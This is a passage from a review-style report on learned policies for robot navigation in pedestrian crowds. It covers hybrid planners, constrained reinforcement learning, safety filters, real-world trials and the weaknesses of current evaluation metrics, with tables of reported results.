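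In each cycle, the network uses the states of the robot and the other agents to choose a subgoal that the robot could reach within two seconds. The planner then forecasts the paths of the nearest six agents, assuming constant velocity. It looks for a series of accelerations that brings the robot as close to the subgoal as possible while keeping it clear of all six agents at each of 20 stages. The robot carries out the first acceleration, and the cycle starts again. If the planner finds no solution, the robot slows down. The network takes about 2 milliseconds and the planner under 20.

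Brito and colleagues trained the network with the planner running. In training, 80% of the other agents cooperated to varying degrees, and the rest drove straight ahead, weaved or went round in circles. The table gives results from 200 simulated cases for each number of agents, with the same mixture of behaviours. Times cover successful runs only.

| Method | Failures with 6 / 8 / 10 agents, % | Mean time with 6 / 8 / 10 agents, s |
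|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 13 / 22 / 22 | 11.2 / 11.3 / 11.0 |
| GA3C-CADRL | 17 / 23 / 29 | 13.7 / 13.7 / 14.4 |
| GA3C-CADRL, retrained with realistic acceleration | 6 / 10 / 13 | 15.3 / 16.1 / 16.7 |
| Planner with learned subgoals | 0 / 0 / 0 | 12.7 / 12.9 / 13.3 |

The planner alone failed in up to 22% of cases, even though it had hard collision constraints. In one scene, Brito and colleagues traced a collision to the planner's short horizon and the robot's limited acceleration. The planner also assumed that pedestrians move at constant velocity, so its forecast was wrong for every agent that weaved or circled. The same planner with learned subgoals never failed in 600 runs, so the subgoals must have kept the robot out of situations that the planner couldn't handle. The subgoals added 1.5 to 2.3 seconds to the average trip, but the combination was still faster than either version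 of GA3C-CADRL.

When every agent used the same method, the planner alone failed in 30% to 36% of cases, and the planner combined with the learned policy failed in at most 2%. This comparison suggests that the policy corrects the planner at least as much as the planner corrects the policy. The policy had never trained among copies of itself, so the low failure rate is some evidence that it generalises. But all the tests were in simulation, and the mixed crowd behaved exactly as in training.

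### Building limits into training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on something unwanted, and training maximises the reward within that limit. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to limit the robot's intrusions into people's space, with the error circles described earlier for the same group's 2025 policy.

Each cycle starts with a forecast of each person's next five positions. The method then updates the radii of the error circles around those positions. It keeps three versions of each radius, which adjust at different speeds, and favours whichever has done best recently. The network receives the forecasts and radii and outputs a velocity. The simulator then measures how deeply the robot intrudes into a 0.25 m margin around each person or into the error circles around their next two forecast positions.

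During training, the robot loses reward at each step in proportion to its deepest intrusion, with a weight λ. Training raises λ when recent runs have exceeded a budget for total intrusion, and lowers it when they have stayed under. The budget was about 0.16 m per run, so four steps with a 4 cm intrusion would use it up. The designer sets the amount of intrusion to allow and no longer has to guess how heavily to penalise it.

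The table compares ways of training the same network. Every version takes the error radii as inputs and is tested in the crowd used for training. Figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 1,250 cases.

| Training method | Success, % | Collisions, % | Time, s | Time spent intruding, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for intruding | 94.1 | 5.9 | 13.4 | 8.8 |
| Fixed penalty for intruding | 94.9 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
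| Limit on the collision rate | 93.8 | 5.7 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Limit on intrusions | 96.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 2.7 |

Limiting collisions directly didn't work. Policies trained with a limit set to match a 3% collision rate collided in 5.7% of test runs and were the slowest. Yao and colleagues explain that a collision comes only at the end of a run, which gives training little information about what caused it, whereas intrusions happen throughout.

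The limit on intrusions roughly halved collisions compared with no penalty, but added about four seconds to each trip. It also did better than the fixed penalty, but Yao and colleagues tried only one fixed weight, and a heavier one might have been as safe with the same delay. The better argument for the limit is that a designer can set it directly. In their tests, average intrusions settled near whichever limit the researchers chose.

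However, the budget applies to the average training run and doesn't forbid any single move. Collisions still rose when some people hurried. The error circles also depend on the past predicting the next moment. In a demonstration with a real person who stopped behind the robot, the circle shrank almost to nothing after about three seconds. If the person had then set off suddenly, the circle would have been far too small.

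### Does a filter bring the old problem back?

Everett and colleagues dropped CADRL's lookahead because it assumed that everyone would keep their current velocity for one second. The filter in *NavRL* and the planner of Brito and colleagues make the same assumption, and the planner extends it to two seconds.

A filter could avoid such guesses by assuming only that nobody walks faster than, say, 1.5 m/s, and allowing for the worst case. Under the barrier rule in the example, the robot could then stand still only if everyone was at least 2 m away. At the average densities of the real crowds that Mavrogiannis and colleagues list, four or five people would be within 2 m of the robot. If they were on opposite sides, it would have no permitted move. By this calculation, a filter strict enough to need no guesses about people's intentions would bring back the freezing robot problem in an ordinary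 crowd.

A learned policy can keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used one for this purpose because it accounts for the coordination between robot and person. A filter that assumes pedestrians move at constant velocity ignores this coordination whenever it overrides the policy.

Malmir and colleagues tested their trained policy with a very simple filter that stops the robot's forward motion whenever the smallest time to collision falls below a threshold. The table gives results with ten simulated pedestrians.

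| Robot stops when contact is closer than | Success, % | Collisions with people, % | Timeouts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop rule | 78.8 | 17.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 s | 79.8 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 s | 76.0 | 19.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 s | 68.0 | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 2.0 s | 52.9 | 30.9 | 14.0 |

The robot froze and collided more often as the rule became more cautious. At the strictest setting, collisions nearly doubled because people walked into the stopped robot. Even without the rule, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving slower than 0.2 m/s in 38% of them.

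This result depends on the simulated pedestrians, who steered round the robot but never slowed down for it. Real people would probably walk round a stopped robot more often, and Malmir and colleagues consider a brief stop the safer failure around real people. They conclude that limiting collisions without making the robot freeze will require both an explicit constraint, such as a barrier function, and simulated pedestrians who yield realistically.

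## What happened when these robots met real people?

Researchers have run learned policies on robots in university buildings, a canteen, a museum, a subway station and a shopping mall, and report hardly any collisions. Most of these trials were short demonstrations of one policy on one robot. They are good evidence that a policy trained on simulated people can work outside the simulator, but weak evidence about how often it fails or whether a classical planner would do as well.

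### From the campus to the shopping mall

In the best-documented early trial, Chen and colleagues put the right-handed SA-CADRL policy on a wheeled vehicle in a busy campus building in 2017. The vehicle used a laser scanner to locate itself, three depth cameras to find free floor and four webcams to detect pedestrians. Ten times a second, a separate planner picked a subgoal within 5 m, taking account of walls and furniture, and SA-CADRL chose a velocity in one of the free directions.

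Chen and colleagues gave the vehicle ten random goals, on average more than 50 m apart. It drove at about 1.2 m/s, a normal walking pace, among tourists and students going to lectures, none of whom were involved in the project. On average, 10.2 people a minute came within 2 m of it. A safety driver walked about 5 m behind and never had to take over. The researchers report that the vehicle generally passed people on the right and overtook on the left, but they give no counts.

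Ten trips of 50 m at 1.2 m/s take about seven minutes, in which roughly 70 people would have come within 2 m of the robot. If the trial lasted only that long, a robot that needed help every five minutes on average would still be fairly likely to finish without an intervention. A robot that failed in 26% of runs would still complete ten in a row one time in twenty.

The table lists this trial with later ones. The runs in each row used a single policy, so there is no comparison method to report. Two of the policies are new to this report. The policy in *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* takes a map of nearby pedestrians as input, and the one in *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* uses a graph network for crowded indoor spaces.

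| Policy | Robot | Place and people | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CADRL, 2017 | Wheeled vehicle, 1.2 m/s | Campus building, passers-by | 10 | No intervention |
| Laser-scan policy, 2018 | Turtlebot2 | Crowded canteen | Demonstration | Did not freeze |
| SARL, 2018 | Segway | Not stated | Demonstration | No figures |
| DS-RNN, 2020 | Robot with one camera for detecting people | Pedestrians in various scenarios | Demonstration | Reached its goals |
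| GA3C-CADRL, 2021 | Wheeled robot, 1.2 m/s | 6 pedestrians, goal about 6 m away | Demonstration | Reached its goal |
| Map-based policy, 2021 | Differential-drive robot | Hall with boxes, narrow corridor | Demonstration | Safe in "most environments" |
| Structured graph policy, 2024 | TurtleBot 2i | University building, pedestrians | Demonstration | Failed only when people blocked it on purpose |
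| HiCrowd, 2026 | Custom-built robot, up to 1 m/s | Science museum on a holiday, visitors | 20 | No significant problems |
| NavIsaacLab policy, 2026 | Scout Mini | Busy corridor and crowded lobby | 2 routes | Steered round oncoming people |
| iCrowdNav, 2026 | Robot with depth cameras | Outdoor gym, subway station, shopping mall | 3 sites | Avoided people, including a 109 m trip in the mall |
| CALF, 2026 | TurtleBot 4 | Indoors, 5 to 6 participants | Several | Reached its waypoints |

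The wording for the map-based policy comes from *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021), and "most" means there may have been some failures.

The museum trial has the most runs, but *HiCrowd* reports that a laser scanner also guarded against collisions and a human supervisor accompanied the robot. The researchers modelled the robot and supervisor as a single circle, so the robot kept a wider margin than its own body needed. Visitors may also have made room for the supervisor rather than for the robot. The robot often had to get past about ten people. Twenty trials without a problem are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

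The longest single trip was iCrowdNav's in the mall. Bao and colleagues report that the robot covered 109 m at an average of 0.76 m/s and avoided a pedestrian who suddenly came out from a blind corner. In simulated trips of more than 20 m, the same method had succeeded in 95% of runs in an office and 79% in a hospital. If failures were equally likely on every metre, a 109 m trip would succeed about 81% of the time at the office's rate and 32% at the hospital's, so one successful trip is consistent with either rate.

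Some trials on real robots involve no real people. Malmir and colleagues list nine earlier crowd-navigation methods, six of which had run on a physical robot. They tested their own policy, TASC, on a MiPA service robot moving at half speed among five virtual pedestrians. The robot could not detect people. They describe this as a test of the software and controls, and say a real evaluation would need real people whom the robot can perceive.

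### Learned policies against classical planners

Researchers could test whether a learned policy is better than a classical planner by running both on the same robot in the same place and comparing collisions, near misses, travel time and people's ratings. Such trials seem to be rare. In *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers published between January 2020 and July 2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. In only 16 of them did researchers survey people on the spot about the robot, and in only six of those did they ask about another group's algorithm as well as their own.

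At most six of the 85 papers could therefore contain the trial described above, and Chhetri and colleagues don't report how many of the six compared a learned policy with a classical one. The true number of such trials may be higher, because the review covered only one database and excluded studies of human-robot interaction that proposed no algorithm. The excluded studies could well include user studies of existing planners.

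For HEIGHT, Liu and colleagues compared policies in a hallway and a lounge, measuring success, collisions, timeouts and travel time. They fixed the robot's start and goal and every pedestrian's path. They also ran the robot among dense, unrehearsed crowds in an atrium and outdoors. Fixing people's paths makes the runs comparable, because no policy gets an easier crowd. But people on set paths can't make way for the robot as they otherwise would, which is also the main limitation of the invisible setting. In the atrium, people could react, but every run had a different crowd.

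*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study here that combines real runs, measurements and ratings, but it compares classical controllers with one another. The researchers drove a wheeled Jackal robot at up to 0.6 m/s in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area while a motion-capture system recorded everyone's path. The eight scenarios included passing in a corridor, overtaking, crossing two or three people, a blind turn, and a curious person who followed the robot and got in its way. The researchers ran each scenario three times with different planners and settings, some of which added a penalty for disturbing people.

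They then turned the 24 runs into animations of moving dots seen from above. In Italy, Spain and France, 70 people rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it avoided people in advance. The ratings differed significantly between the three runs of every scenario, so people could tell the controllers apart from the animations alone.

Trepella and colleagues then checked whether 11 common measurements would group the runs the same way the ratings did. They used a score that is 1 when two groupings match exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. All 11 measurements together scored −0.04. The best subset scored 0.54 and consisted of average speed, closest distance, time in the two nearest zones around a person, and a measure of social force. The 0.54 is probably too high, because the researchers tried all 2,047 possible subsets on only 24 runs, and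 some would match well by luck.

The tests of single measurements are more convincing, because several methods produced similar results. The closest distance to a person and the time spent very near people were related to ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Path length predicted ratings poorly. None of the measurements captured smoothness well, including total turning, which the researchers had expected to work.

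These results give some support to the comfort distances used in rewards, since robots that kept farther away got better ratings, but they don't show that 0.2 m is the right threshold. As Trepella and colleagues point out, the participants watched animations and never stood next to the robot. A gap that looks generous from above may feel tight when a heavy robot passes close by.

### People the robot doesn't see

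Researchers usually trace the sim-to-real gap to perception, the robot's dynamics and the way people behave, and they mention perception most often. The DS-RNN robot detected people with one camera that covered about 69° of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues report that noise in the measured positions made the robot behave differently than in the simulator. The museum robot couldn't see people beside or behind it. Bao and colleagues write that hidden people and a limited field of view make it hard to infer intentions in very dense scenes.

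A crowd can also make a robot lose track of its position. For the canteen trial, Fan and colleagues gave the robot a map and used the critic to guide it to places where it could work out its position again.

Velocity is especially hard to measure. Suppose a tracker's position estimates are each off by about 5 cm. If it calculates a person's velocity from two estimates taken 0.1 s apart, the error is about 0.7 m/s, which is half of walking speed. Using estimates half a second apart cuts the error to about 0.14 m/s, but the robot then takes longer to notice when someone stops. Small random errors may not matter much, since SARL coped with them in simulations by Van Der Meer and colleagues. But averaging can't recover a person the tracker misses.

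Adding noise to positions during training can help a policy work on a real robot. SA-CADRL's policy for a campus vehicle was trained this way. It did slightly worse in simulation than the policy trained without noise but behaved more acceptably on the vehicle, so choosing by simulator score would have selected the wrong policy.

Only one of these experiments isolates the effect of a perception problem, and it was run in simulation. CALF collided far less often after training on simulated legs than after training on discs. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* reports that only the best policy, trained on legs, ran on the TurtleBot 4, so the real trial can't show how much the legs helped outside the simulator. The researchers' explanations involving missed people, noisy velocities and narrow camera views are plausible but unconfirmed.

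### Robots that can't turn on the spot

Many policies learn to control a disc that can change velocity instantly, but most robots have wheels and momentum. Malmir and colleagues note that SARL and the relational graph policy both ran on wheeled robots after training on a disc that could move in any direction. The MiPA robot can turn at most 0.8 radians (46°) a second, so a quarter turn takes it about two seconds, during which a person walking at 1.34 m/s covers 2.6 m.

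There is strong evidence, though from simulation, that limits on how quickly a robot can accelerate and turn can ruin a policy. When Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang imposed such limits on GA3C-CADRL's agents, the policy failed in most ten-agent runs. They changed nothing else, so the limits caused the failures in the simulator.

Yet the same kind of policy has worked on real machines. Everett and colleagues used GA3C-CADRL to fly four drones, which swapped places by circling round one another. A motion-capture system measured every drone's position 200 times a second, so perception was close to perfect. The drones flew at only 0.5 m/s, and the policy assumed each had a radius of 0.5 m, which gave them time and space to make up for a slow turn. A ground robot with the same kind of policy drove at 1.2 m/s past six people, three of whom stood still.

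These cases suggest that a mismatch between simulated and real dynamics causes problems when the robot has little room, but none of the trials among people varied the robot's dynamics alone. The easiest remedy is to train with the robot's real limits. Xia and colleagues gave the real robot the same parameters as the simulated one before running their policy in the corridor and the lobby. Liu and colleagues trained HEIGHT with random errors added to the simulated robot's movements. Malmir and colleagues went further and trained on a detailed 3D model of MiPA, which never reverses because its sensors face forwards.

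### People who block, test or ignore the robot

*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) reports that a TurtleBot among real people reached its goals without collisions whether they reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when they deliberately blocked its way. The researchers say that nobody behaved like this in training, and conclude that the policy was fitted too closely to its simulated people.

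This comes close to an experiment, because the robot and the building stayed the same while people's behaviour changed. It shows that blocking defeated the robot. The explanation about training is still only a suggestion, since testing it would require a second policy trained among people who block. A person who keeps stepping in front of a small robot like the TurtleBot can nearly always stop it, however it was trained, so it is more useful to ask whether the robot stops safely or tries to push through.

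Other trials included difficult people but did not measure their effect. Bao and colleagues report that people in the outdoor gym often blocked iCrowdNav's path and the robot turned to give them space. In GA3C-CADRL's demonstration, nobody told the six pedestrians how to behave, and the ones who walked cooperated to varying degrees. The curious person in the Jackal trials had instructions to get in the way, so that scenario shows how controllers handle this behavior but not how often real visitors do it.

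The best evidence on how people's behaviour affects these robots concerns whether people yield, and it comes from simulation. Yao and colleagues trained a policy among simulated people who reacted to the robot, and it failed about half the time among simulated people who ignored it. Liu and colleagues list the opposite mismatch, training among people who never react, as a limitation of DS-RNN. For HEIGHT, they based the simulated people's routes on how people walked in the buildings where the robot would run. This should make the policy more reliable there, but it makes success in those buildings weaker evidence that the policy would work in buildings the researchers had not studied.

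None of these trials measured how often people hesitated or whether the robot caused the hesitation. Real robots with learned policies have therefore provided little evidence about the reciprocal dance.

### What the scores can predict

In the *SocNavBench* simulator, SA-CADRL often hit the recorded pedestrians, who could not react, but on a real campus it needed no intervention. The campus vehicle differed from the simulated robot in having a separate planner for walls, but much of the difference in results is most likely because students and tourists stepped aside.

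A simulated failure with a physical cause should also happen in the real world. A robot that can't turn in time in a good simulation of its wheels won't turn in time in a lobby. A failure caused by how the simulated pedestrians behave may disappear among real people, as many of TASC's simulated collisions probably would. Success among simulated pedestrians who always yield is an equally poor guide to how a robot will do in a real crowd.

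Better predictions of how people will move don't guarantee better navigation either. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) notes that assuming pedestrians keep a constant velocity predicts their movement about as well as recent deep networks do. The paper therefore examines how much the steady gains on prediction benchmarks help a robot in a crowd.

Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) describes a symposium where many participants wanted evaluations to collect people's opinions of the robot. Others argued that some important questions, such as how an algorithm responds to moving obstacles, can be answered without them. The paper concludes that methods have become fragmented and that no comprehensive one exists yet.

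Of the 85 papers reviewed by Chhetri and colleagues, 53 compared their method with someone else's using measurements, 17 measured only their own, and 15 gave no measurements of navigation. Thirty-eight papers used no social measure, such as distance to people. Of the 69 papers that used any measure, 36 gave no reason for their choice.

The most common non-social measures were success, time, collisions and path length. In the ratings that Trepella and colleagues collected, path length was among the worst predictors of people's opinions. The closest distance to a person, which Chhetri and colleagues found to be one of the most common social measures, was among the best.

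Weak comparisons between methods are a bigger problem. In the review, 26 papers claimed that their method beat the others they tested, and 22 of these used at most two measures or at most two rival methods. It is much easier to come first on two measures than on eight. Reporting only success and travel time can also favor a robot that hurries past people, because neither number gets worse when someone has to jump out of the way.
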